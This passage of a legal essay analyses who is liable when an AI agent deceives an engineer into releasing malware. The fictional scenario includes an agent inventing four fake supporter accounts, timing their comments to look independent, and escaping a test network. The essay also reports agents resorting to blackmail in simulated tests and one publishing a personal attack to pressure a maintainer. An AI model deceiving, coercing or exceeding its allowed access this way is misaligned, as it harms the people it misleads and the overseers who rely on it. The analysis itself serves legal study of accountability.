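A contractual cap that limits a negligence claim may not limit a fraud claim. *LLM let you down?*, an article by the law firm CMS about suing AI vendors, notes that a contract cannot exclude liability for fraud. In England, the victim's carelessness doesn't reduce damages for deceit, so a fraudster cannot reduce the award by arguing that the release engineer should have run another scan. To get these advantages, a claimant has to show that somebody had a guilty mind.

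### The elements of deceit

Deceit is the civil wrong of fraud. English law requires four things, and American law is broadly similar:

- A false statement: the four accounts claimed to be four people, and one of them reported a test that no independent user had run.
- Knowledge or recklessness: the person responsible knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true. Carelessness is not enough. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), tramway directors told investors that their company had the right to use steam power, because they honestly thought official consent was a formality. The authorities refused consent, but the House of Lords held that the directors had not committed deceit.
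- Intended reliance: the person responsible meant the claimant to act on the statement.
- Reliance and loss: the engineer approved the code at least partly because of the messages, and the loss followed.

The engineer's company is the natural claimant, since the messages went to its employee and it may have paid its customers $1 million. The customers never saw the messages, so they would struggle to prove they relied on them.

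If a criminal ran the agent, all four elements of fraud are present, even if the criminal did not read every message. Someone who tells an agent to get malicious code accepted by any means, and expects it to invent people to do so, intends those lies much as if they had hired a con artist.

Suppose instead that a security firm was running a lawful test, as AISI was, and the agent invented the four accounts to reach its goal. The statements are still false, the engineer still relied on them, and the loss is the same. But nobody at the firm knew about the messages, and the law doesn't treat the agent as a person who could know anything. Young (2026) observes in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. Criminal law has a similar gap, because a designer could argue that any fault was human but that a machine committed the physical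 act (Monash Lens, *The rise of the 'machine defendant'*, 2024).

No English court has decided such a case. The most authoritative opinion comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UKJT, analyses harm that nobody intended. The law firm Freshfields quotes the test for deceit by a chatbot in its summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Under that test, the developer or user must have intended the false output or been reckless about its truth, and must have "intended that someone would believe it to be true".

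The last requirement is probably the hardest for the engineer's company to meet. A security firm that read about the AISI incident, then gave a similar agent open internet access and didn't watch it, might well be reckless about what the agent wrote. But if the firm expected the agent to stay inside a test network, it did not intend any outsider to believe what the agent wrote. A business that uses an agent to write to potential customers is more exposed to liability, because it wants them to believe the messages. If the business knows the agent often invents satisfied users but leaves it running, it arguably meets the whole test.

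A claimant can't easily prove the dishonesty that fraud requires by combining the states of mind of different people. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made a false statement about a bungalow in good faith. The owner knew the facts that made it false, but didn't know what the agent was saying. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement, because neither of them was dishonest. By analogy, a developer's knowledge that its model sometimes deceives people, combined with a deployer's wish to get a task done, does not amount to fraud.

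### Judging the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules based on intention could give immunity to anyone who replaces a human with software. They propose that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had acted reasonably.

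In the release engineer's case, the presumption satisfies the intention requirement, because it is foreseeable that an engineer who reads four supportive messages will approve the code. The security firm would then be liable if it had acted unreasonably, for example by giving the agent internet access without live monitoring.

Ayres and Balkin have a good argument for dropping the requirement of a guilty mind when the deceiver is software. The law often requires a guilty mind in order to protect human freedom, since people who feared liability for every honest mistake would say and do less. Software has no such freedom to protect. Ayres and Balkin add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. If an employee of the security firm had invented the four reviewers in the course of work, the firm could have been vicariously liable for deceit.

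However, humans, or companies made up of humans, would have to pay. Because reasonableness is the test for negligence, the proposal could turn poor supervision into fraud, with damages that no contract can cap and a reputation for dishonesty. Ayres and Balkin develop their approach for defamation and copyright, and applying it to deceit extends it by analogy. Their standard seems a fair way to decide whether a deployer should pay at all, but the special consequences of fraud are easier to justify for people who knew about the lies.

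Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would attribute an algorithm's conduct to the corporation behind it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, cite his *Vicarious Liability for AI* among several competing views of how tort law should treat AI systems. Under his approach, the security firm would in effect have sent the four messages itself, but the company would still have to prove that the firm knew the statements in them were false. A court would therefore have to attribute the agent's apparent state of mind, as well as its conduct, to the firm.

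In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) defend something close to that further step. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what is in someone's mind. Courts infer it from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would use a set of factors to decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and would hold human principals responsible for that conduct. They think Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far the law has already moved away from private mental states. The AISI agent planned to delay its second account's comment so that the comment would look independent. A court would readily infer an intention to deceive if a human had written that plan.

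English courts would find this hard to adopt without changing the law. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT rules out vicarious liability for an AI tool. Making the tool a legal person might not help much. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always operated through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI system with legal status but no officeholder or money would be a poor defendant.

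### What the programmer or operator knew

An appeal court has already had to decide whose state of mind counts when software acts, though in a contract dispute. In 2017, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine led a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 should not profit from their mistake.

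In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, because the trading programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The court asked whether he had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would accept the offer in question, and whether he had intended to take advantage of that mistake. The majority found that he had not, and Quoine lost.

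Taken literally, this test helps the engineer's company very little, because nobody programmed the four messages. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that a deterministic algorithm only applies rules that somebody set beforehand. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and its developer may be unable to say why it gave one response rather than another.

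Two other parts of the Singapore ruling apply better to AI systems. The court expected the programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. By analogy, a developer could know that its model tends to invent supporters without having predicted Lena Brandt, the fictitious engineer in the AISI incident. The court also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made.

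The point about later knowledge may be the most useful for a fraud claim. Suppose the security firm's staff notice the first fake reviewer on Monday but let the agent continue because it is making progress. The engineer approves the code on Tuesday. By then, the staff know about the lie and have chosen to benefit from it. An English court could plausibly find deceit on those facts without a new theory of AI intent, although none has done so. Staff who deliberately avoided the logs would not be much safer. The Singapore court treated wilful blindness, or "shutting one's eyes to the obvious", as actual knowledge.

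### Negligent misrepresentation

A claimant who can't prove that the defendant knew a statement was false can try negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement rather than a dishonest one. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) applied it to a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline would not consider claims after travel.

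Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Rivers, a member of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, wrote that the airline was in effect claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

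Moffatt also had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, which was easy because an airline has a commercial relationship with its passengers. The four accounts had no such relationship with the release engineer, and the security firm's name appeared nowhere. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the UKJT would look for a person who had adopted, authorised or held out the statements as their own. An agent that hides who runs it therefore weakens the claim against its deployer, which is odd because the false identities are part of what makes the deception so serious.

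*Moffatt* is more helpful if the software company's own chatbot told customers that the security team had cleared an update. Those customers could argue that they relied on the company's word as Moffatt did, although the tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts and a contract might limit the claim. The engineer's company would probably have to sue the security firm for ordinary negligence, and it might also have a product liability claim against the developer.

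### Whether the deceived employee has committed a crime

The engineer put malware on customers' computers, which could have been a serious offence if the engineer had known what the code did. Under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer knew the act was unauthorised, and an engineer who honestly believed the code was a bug fix did not know this.

In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom an offender uses to carry out a crime without the person realising it. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a small child gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself. If a criminal ran the AI agent, the engineer is in much the same position as the child. If no human intended the crime, there may be no offender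 to convict, but this does not make the engineer guilty.

An engineer who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it loses this protection. The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately avoid learning of it. Skipping a scan to save six hours does not meet this test, but skipping it to avoid finding suspected malware probably does. John Hind lost his job for choosing not to check his managing director's payments, but that choice would not have met the test, because he had no idea that he was dealing with a fraudster.

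Fraud by false representation, an offence under the Fraud Act 2006, looks easier to commit by accident because it is enough to know that a statement *might* be untrue. The law firm WilmerHale warns in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) that an employee who understands the limits of AI and approves its text without checking may look dishonest. In its hypothetical case, a finance director who knows a contract is unsigned approves an AI-written announcement that it is complete, hoping to raise the share price.

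That director is very different from a deceived employee. Nearly everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes, but knowing this is not the same as recognising a real risk in a particular statement. The prosecution must also prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain, cause a loss or expose somebody to a risk of loss. A jury judges dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, after deciding what the defendant actually knew or believed. An engineer who believed the assistant's false report of a security clearance should have a good defence, even if believing it was careless.

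An AI agent may also use threats. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe earlier tests in simulated companies in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail, and note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this. They also describe a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, to make him change his mind after he rejected its code.

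An employee who knowingly released malware under such pressure would have a weak defence of duress. English law requires a threat of death or serious injury that the employee had no reasonable way to escape, such as by going to the police. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a smuggler faced exposure of his homosexuality, financial pressure and threats to his life. Only the threats of death or injury could support the defence, although the jury could consider them alongside the other pressures. Blackmail over an affair would therefore not excuse the release, but it might reduce the sentence.

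Duress can probably come from software, though the question is still open. English courts already recognise duress of circumstances, in which a danger forces somebody to break the law without any human ordering them to. The employee would still have to reasonably believe that the agent, or somebody acting on its messages, could carry out the threat.

### The offence of failing to prevent fraud

Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation can be guilty of an offence in the UK when someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit. "Large" means meeting two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, or more than 250 employees. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

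Software alone almost certainly cannot trigger the failure to prevent fraud offence, though this is an interpretation of the statute and not settled law. EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* lists a fraud by an associated person among the elements of the offence. Official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, gives employees, agents, subsidiaries and people who provide services for the organisation as examples of associated persons. An "agent" here is a legal person with authority to act for another, so an AI agent does not qualify merely because it is called one. The underlying fraud also needs a human or corporate offender. Clifford Chance's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2024) describes fraud by false representation as committed "by a person dishonestly making" the statement. The Fraud Act's provision for machines covers only people who submit false statements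 to them.

A human who uses the software can trigger the offence. If a salesperson tells an AI agent to win customers by inventing reviews, the salesperson may commit fraud and the company may be guilty of failing to prevent it. Vague instructions are harder to judge. WilmerHale cites research by Köbis and colleagues that people find it easier to be dishonest when they can delegate to an AI system, particularly when they can ask for an outcome without asking for a lie. A prompt such as "highlight commercial progress" is not proof of fraud, but investigators can consider it alongside what the employee knew.

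The release engineer's company is unlikely to be liable for this offence over the four messages. The engineer was not dishonest, and Mondaq's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* notes that an organisation is not liable for a fraud of which it was the intended victim. The security firm would also avoid liability unless one of its people had committed fraud for its benefit. The offence does not currently extend to AI agents. Parliament could change this, which would give deployers a strong reason to adopt prevention procedures.

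### Whether insurance requires a human fraudster

A company that can't find a fraudster to sue may turn to its insurer. Crime policies often cover social engineering, but some describe the deceiver in terms that could exclude an AI agent acting unprompted. Carlton Fields' *Federal court rejects computer fraud coverage for social engineering loss* describes a Travelers policy that required the impersonator to be "a natural person". Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage* refers only to "a person". PropertyCasualty360's *Court* (2026) quotes a Spinnaker endorsement under which coverage depends on who the emailed instruction appeared to come from.

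| Policy wording | If a criminal used AI to deceive the employee | If an AI agent deceived the employee unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Travelers: misleading "by a natural person impersonating" a vendor or employee | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Intact: fraud by "a person purporting to be" a vendor, client or employee | Probably covered | Arguable either way |
| Spinnaker: an instruction "purporting to be from" a business contact or employee | Probably covered | Probably covered |

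These answers are interpretations, since none of the three sources describes a ruling on an AI agent. They also hold only if the loss meets the policy's other conditions, which can easily defeat a claim. In the Spinnaker case, the policyholder, a law firm deceived by a false client, lost despite its policy endorsement.

In *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, written for the insurance broker WTW, Wells (2026) says crime insurers continue to suggest that the use of AI won't affect an otherwise valid claim. She still advises companies to check that the policy does not require a natural person to give the fraudulent instruction. Lion Specialty, also a broker, calls it an open question whether an AI-made voice counts as "posing" as someone in its newsletter *Your crime insurance dishonest act definition requires a human perpetrator*. If a criminal cloned the voice, the better view is surely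 that the criminal was posing. Whether anyone was posing is more doubtful when no human chose the impersonation.

Some insurers now expressly exclude AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes an exclusion by the insurer Berkley for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Berkley wrote it for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciaries, but Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports similar language in crime policies. Cyber insurance is moving toward covering AI losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The law firm Fenwick notes that some cyber insurers have added wording confirming that they cover deepfake fraud.

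Social engineering cover typically pays for money or property that a deceived employee handed over. The release engineer approved code instead, so this cover may not pay for the company's compensation to customers. The company would then look to its professional liability policy, the type of policy in which the broadest AI exclusions have appeared. The words quoted from Berkley's exclusion are not limited to AI that the policyholder uses, so an insurer could argue that they remove cover when an outsider's AI agent deceived the engineer.

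## Claims against the companies that built and ran the AI system

If the insurer won't pay and there is no fraudster to sue, the release engineer's company may turn to the businesses that built and ran the agent. Suppose again that a security firm ran the agent in a lawful test, using a model that a separate developer had trained. Neither business wanted the four false accounts, so the engineer's company would have to prove that one of them was careless, or find a rule that makes a business pay without such proof. The American lawsuits over AI chatbots mostly concern users who were physically harmed, so a company whose employee was deceived would have to argue by analogy.

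### What care each company owes

The developer decides how to train and test the model. Reasonable care probably includes checking whether the model deceives people when a task is hard, training it not to, and telling deployers what the tests found. The deployer decides what the agent does in a particular case. It should give clear instructions, limit the agent's access to what the task needs, and have someone monitor the agent who can stop it. If the AISI incident had caused a loss, a claimant would have pointed to the open internet access and the lack of live monitoring.

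In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) place a deployer's carelessness under two existing categories of American negligence law. Negligent selection would cover a security firm that chose an agent without finding out how it behaves. Negligent supervision would cover a firm that let the agent write to strangers overnight without anyone reading the messages.

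The same precaution can be reasonable for one company and pointless for another. Suppose that 10,000 businesses run a model, that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and that $2 million of extra training would halve this chance. The training would prevent an expected loss of:

10,000 × 0.05% × $1 million = $5 million

A reasonable developer would pay for that training, but it is worth only $500 to any one deployer. By contrast, cutting off internet access costs a deployer almost nothing if the task doesn't need it, while the developer can't know what each task needs. The figures are invented, but Gabison and Xian note the underlying problem that users may be unable to spot a flaw in an agent, or to fix one they find.

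Under English law, the deployer is probably easier to hold liable than the developer. The UKJT's statement on AI liability isn't binding, but courts are likely to consider it. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UKJT thinks a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model would mostly not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions a possible exception for developers who have created a "source of danger". Even so, the security firm looks like a better defendant than the developer.

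The engineer's company would still have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care over a purely financial loss. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, which discusses the UKJT's earlier draft, reports that the analysis is essentially the same for physical and financial loss. But that analysis includes the duty of care, so the courts' usual caution about imposing one for financial loss still applies.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the lie

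Both companies would argue that nobody could have predicted that the AI system would invent four people. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks this argument is weak when a human misuses an AI system or the system malfunctions. The harder case is an alignment failure, in which the system pursues goals other than those humans gave it. The result then depends on how generally the court describes the risk. Researchers had warned for years that an agent might deceive someone to finish a task, though nobody could have predicted the details. Lior favours the general description, because otherwise companies could escape liability by arguing that the technology they chose to sell is unpredictable.

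This seems right up to a point. If the risk can be described as "AI sometimes causes harm", every harm is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. It would be sensible to require a description specific enough to suggest a precaution. "An agent with internet access may deceive outsiders" is specific enough, because a deployer can restrict the agent's access or read its messages before they go out.

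The UKJT leaves room for such a claim. Slaughter and May report its view that a developer or deployer could be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) questions whether courts should require foreseeability for systems that behave so unpredictably. Without that requirement, though, the security firm could be liable in negligence for a danger that no reasonable firm would have guarded against, which would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

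### California's bar on blaming the AI

Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. A California law, AB 316, has since banned a similar defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, the bill's author, on cases in which AI had led children to harm themselves, but the law applies to any kind of harm.

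The law does not create a new claim, and it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). Under the law, the security firm can't argue "the agent did this, so we aren't responsible", but it can still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent in a test network to write to strangers. Those arguments are close enough that courts will probably have to decide how to distinguish them.

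The word "used" may also deprive employees of a defense. If an engineer relies on the employer's AI assistant and a customer sues the engineer personally, the engineer has arguably "used" the assistant and can't blame its autonomy either, but could still argue that it was reasonable to believe the assistant. The bar on blaming the AI's autonomy would not apply to an engineer deceived by somebody else's agent, because that engineer has not used it.

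Even if a company has lost an excuse, the claimant still needs evidence of fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts look for it in the AI system itself. Courts would examine the goals the system pursued, the consequences it could predict and the safeguards its makers built in, then trace these features back to human choices. For example, if an agent could send email but had no check on false identities, that would be evidence against whoever set it up that way. This approach seems useful as long as courts remember that a carefully designed agent can still behave badly.

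### The case for negligence and the gap in it

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that negligence is the only tort, or civil wrong, that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, and that it should remain the foundation of their liability. Negligence can cover models that are stolen, released free to the public or used only inside the company that built them, which more specialised rules may miss. It also lets courts weigh a model's benefits to people who never pay for it. Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm without crediting them for those benefits, so they might withhold useful capabilities.

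The main weakness, which Ramakrishnan identifies himself, is that ordinary American doctrine imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, the kind that social engineering causes. He imagines a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Even a careless developer would owe the stranger nothing. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender that relied on a carelessly prepared, inaccurate audit report could not recover its money from the accountants because it had no special relationship with them. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to the owner of an escaped parrot whose chatter about share prices persuades someone to invest, and the law treats the two alike, though almost everyone would distinguish them.

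The release engineer's company falls into this gap if its loss is the money it paid to customers. An engineer who lost a job over the deception would also struggle to recover, because lost wages are a financial loss and American negligence law compensates people for emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Customers whose computers or files the malware damaged have a stronger claim, because they can recover financial losses resulting from that damage.

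Ramakrishnan would close the gap with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things, such as fraud, that would be serious wrongs if a human did them. He argues that developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, that victims depend on developers' care, and that a developer has made the agent rather than hired it. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider.

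That case does not fully support his argument. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he was a particular risk. Knowing that AI models sometimes deceive people is much less specific. The closest parallel would be a developer that released this model after its own tests had shown the model inventing supporters. Holding developers liable on that basis would give them a reason not to run the tests, and Ramakrishnan concedes that any liability can discourage them from investigating the harm they cause.

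His proposed duty would also make the employee's conduct relevant again. He thinks the argument for the duty is strong when the victim reasonably relied on the lie, but he is unsure whether it should cover people who had no good reason to believe it. The developer, like everyone else, would therefore have an incentive to argue that the engineer should have run the scan.

Claimants also have trouble proving carelessness, because the evidence of how a model was trained is in the developer's files, and many of the experts who could explain it have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. This is one reason other scholars favour strict liability. Ramakrishnan would instead let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The four false accounts would probably qualify. The jury would not have to draw the inference, and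 a developer could answer it by showing that it had tested the model properly. This seems a fair compromise, because it spares the claimant a search through the developer's records without making the developer pay for every lie. Neither the new duty nor the malfunction rule is settled law.

### Whether a deployer answers for an AI agent as for a human one

Gabison and Xian point out that an AI agent is not an agent under American law, because it cannot agree to act for anyone. Kolt accepts that agency law does not apply directly but draws ideas from it, and finds its approach to instructions helpful. A human agent must interpret an instruction in light of what the person giving it reasonably wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification, so a contractor told to try everything still may not forge references.

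Kolt also warns that borrowing agency law carelessly could reward bad behaviour. A business is less likely to be liable for someone it doesn't control, so a deployer could reduce its liability by failing to control its AI agent. He prefers another agency-law rule, close to ordinary negligence, which makes a business liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under a third rule, agents with special skills must take more care. Kolt worries that applying it to AI would lead well-resourced developers to avoid specialised products and leave them to companies that build less safe ones. The UKJT's view that developers of narrow applications are easier to sue could have a similar effect.

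Lior would go further and treat those who control an AI agent like employers, who are liable for what their employees do even if they themselves were careful. An employer is usually not liable when the employee was on a "frolic", meaning business of their own. Lior argues that an AI agent has no business of its own, so this exception would never apply. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He thinks it would strain the doctrine to say that an agent sent to buy party supplies was doing its task if it started an unrelated conversation and defrauded the other person.

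This disagreement matters less for the release engineer, because the agent lied to finish its task. A court could hold an employer liable on similar facts without deciding whether AI agents have frolics. Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that an employer-style rule focuses on what each model knew instead of what the company did. Suppose the security firm used four agents, and the first told the others that its code was safe and approved. The other three might each have repeated something false without any sign that it was a lie. The firm's liability shouldn't depend on whether it used one agent or four.

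The UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI system, but its final statement contains an exception of sorts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Some duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, are "non-delegable", which means that whoever owes them remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. If an employer's own AI assistant threatened an employee so severely that the employee developed a psychiatric illness, the employer might be liable even if it had not been careless in adopting the assistant. The duty protects employees from injury at work, so it would not help the engineer's company recover $1 million from the security firm.

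### Product liability

A claimant in a product liability case may not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the harm. In the United States, claims that chatbots were defectively designed have made some progress. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that an AI chatbot was a product and let the case continue. The parties agreed to settle it in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Ramakrishnan also lists seven suits filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. He reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although a Missouri appeals court has treated a ride-hailing app as a product.

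Even a definite ruling that AI models are products would do little to help the engineer's company. American product liability law covers harm to people or property, but the company lost money. The deceived engineer is also a bystander, because the security firm was the customer. In one case that Ramakrishnan criticises, a court dismissed a claim over fertiliser that somebody had made into a weapon, because the victim couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that reasoned similarly might ask what the security firm expected of its agent, rather than what a stranger was entitled to expect.

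The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, but only software that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It compensates natural persons for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used professionally, and purely financial loss. A defrauded employer therefore cannot use it to recover the money it lost. At most, a company such as an insurer could take over an injured person's claim.

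The directive could expose the release engineer's company to more claims. An update that contains malware is itself a defective product, and the company that released it is the manufacturer. If the malware destroyed a private customer's family photographs, the customer could claim against the company without proving that the engineer or anyone else was careless. The company could not defend itself by blaming the outsider who inserted the malware, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the customer. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteer maintainers like those in the AISI incident but not a business that builds their code into a commercial product.

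### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be financial and can fall on somebody else. The case of an engineer who approves malware because of four invented users seems to fit this description well.

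The word "purposefully" is hard to apply here. The ban applies whether the distortion was the objective or only the effect, which suggests that nobody at the security firm had to want it. But the technique itself must be purposeful, and it is unclear whether an agent's own choice of tactics is enough. If it is, a company could breach the ban by deploying an agent that turns to deception unprompted. Otherwise, the ban mainly covers companies that design or deploy AI systems to manipulate people.

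It is also disputed whether the Act applies to an agent that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can argue that it planned a test inside a simulation, so the agent's escape didn't turn the exercise into real-world testing. This argument is plausible when the agent broke through a barrier, but much weaker when the company deliberately gave the agent open internet access, because the agent could then reach real people from the start. A separate exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it would be hard to claim for an internal model that also writes the company's code.

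Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the victim. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't address private-law liability. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but, according to Mishcon de Reya, has dropped it. A victim would therefore have to rely on national law, where a breach of the Act might help show that the company fell below a reasonable standard.

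### What contracts leave of these claims

Businesses that buy AI services usually have a contract with the supplier, and SCL describe contracts as the main way to allocate AI risk along the supply chain. If the supplier promised that an assistant would report security clearances accurately, the buyer can sue for breach of that promise without having to establish a duty of care over financial loss. Suppliers rarely promise that much, and their standard terms often warn that output may be wrong.

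Suppliers also often cap claims at a year's fees, as the engineer's company may do with its own customers. If the company pays $40,000 a year for its assistant and loses $1 million, such a cap limits its claim to 4% of the loss. Another clause may exclude lost profits. Where the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability for negligence, but it is less likely to do so for a large business that negotiated its terms. A supplier cannot use a contract to limit its liability under the EU's product directive, but this does not help a defrauded company.

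An indemnity shifts the loss instead of limiting it. Suppose the security firm has promised to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the firm's use of the model. If the engineer's company sues the developer and wins, the developer can recover the money from the security firm, even though the flaw was in the training. The developer then has less reason to fix the flaw, unless the security firm can't afford to pay.

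Neither kind of clause normally binds a company that hasn't signed the contract, so the engineer's company can sue the developer for the full $1 million if it can establish a duty of care. For its own assistant, the company has a contractual claim, which is easier to bring but may be worth only $40,000. Gabison and Xian favour using contracts to divide these risks, but they add that courts and legislators must first clarify who is liable without one. Until that happens, neither side negotiating a contract knows what it is giving up by signing.

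### Who can sue in each case

If a criminal ran the agent, the criminal is the deployer and the only other likely target is the developer. The UKJT thinks claims against the developer will usually fail. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer would be liable for a criminal's misuse only if its AI was obviously dangerous or it should have prevented the misuse. A developer might be liable, for example, if its monitoring flagged an account for writing fraudulent emails but it left the account open for another month. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would not cover criminals' misuse, because he wants it to apply to agents that misbehave themselves. He rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud, which could make a programming teacher liable for a dishonest pupil's fraud.

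If another organisation ran the agent for a lawful purpose, that organisation (the deployer) and the developer are both possible defendants. The claim against the deployer seems stronger if the agent had access it didn't need or was unmonitored. The claim against the developer is stronger if the agent ignored the deployer's sensible instructions. The engineer's company may not know which of these happened until it sees the logs, so it would probably sue both if it could identify them.

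If the AI system is the employer's own assistant, the employer is the deployer and cannot sue itself for choosing or supervising the assistant badly. It can sue the supplier, subject to the contract, but the supplier would probably reply that the employer relied on the assistant's word instead of a real security check. Customers who sue the employer may also try to sue the developer. If a criminal steered the assistant through instructions hidden in a document, the employer could also argue that the developer should have made the assistant more resistant to a known form of attack. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), an employer that has to compensate an injured employee under a non-delegable duty may be able to recover some of the money from the AI developer.

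Most of these claims are unavailable when an AI laboratory's own model deceives one of its employees, because the developer, deployer and employer are the same company. The laboratory has no supplier to sue and no contract to enforce. If the model tricks a researcher into deleting $1 million of the laboratory's data, the laboratory bears the loss. It could in theory try to recover the money from the researcher, but it would be blaming an employee for being deceived by a model that the laboratory itself had built, deployed and failed to control.

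Outsiders can still sue, and they no longer have to work out which company was at fault. If the model persuades an engineer to release code that damages customers' computers, the customers can argue that the laboratory was careless as developer, deployer and employer. Ramakrishnan notes that American product liability law would not apply to the model, because the laboratory never sold or distributed it, and treats this as an important reason to keep negligence liability. The EU's directive may be wider, since it can cover a product that a business puts into service without selling. The released code is a separate product, so customers could have a product liability claim over the code even if they have none over the model.

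The deceived employee may have a claim too, but only for certain kinds of harm. An English employee with a psychiatric illness could rely on the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, while an American employee would usually have to seek workers' compensation instead of suing for negligence. Shareholders might sue the directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a known danger, though they would need to show more than a single bad decision. If the model harmed nobody outside the company and no employee fell ill, there may be nobody with both a reason and a right to sue.

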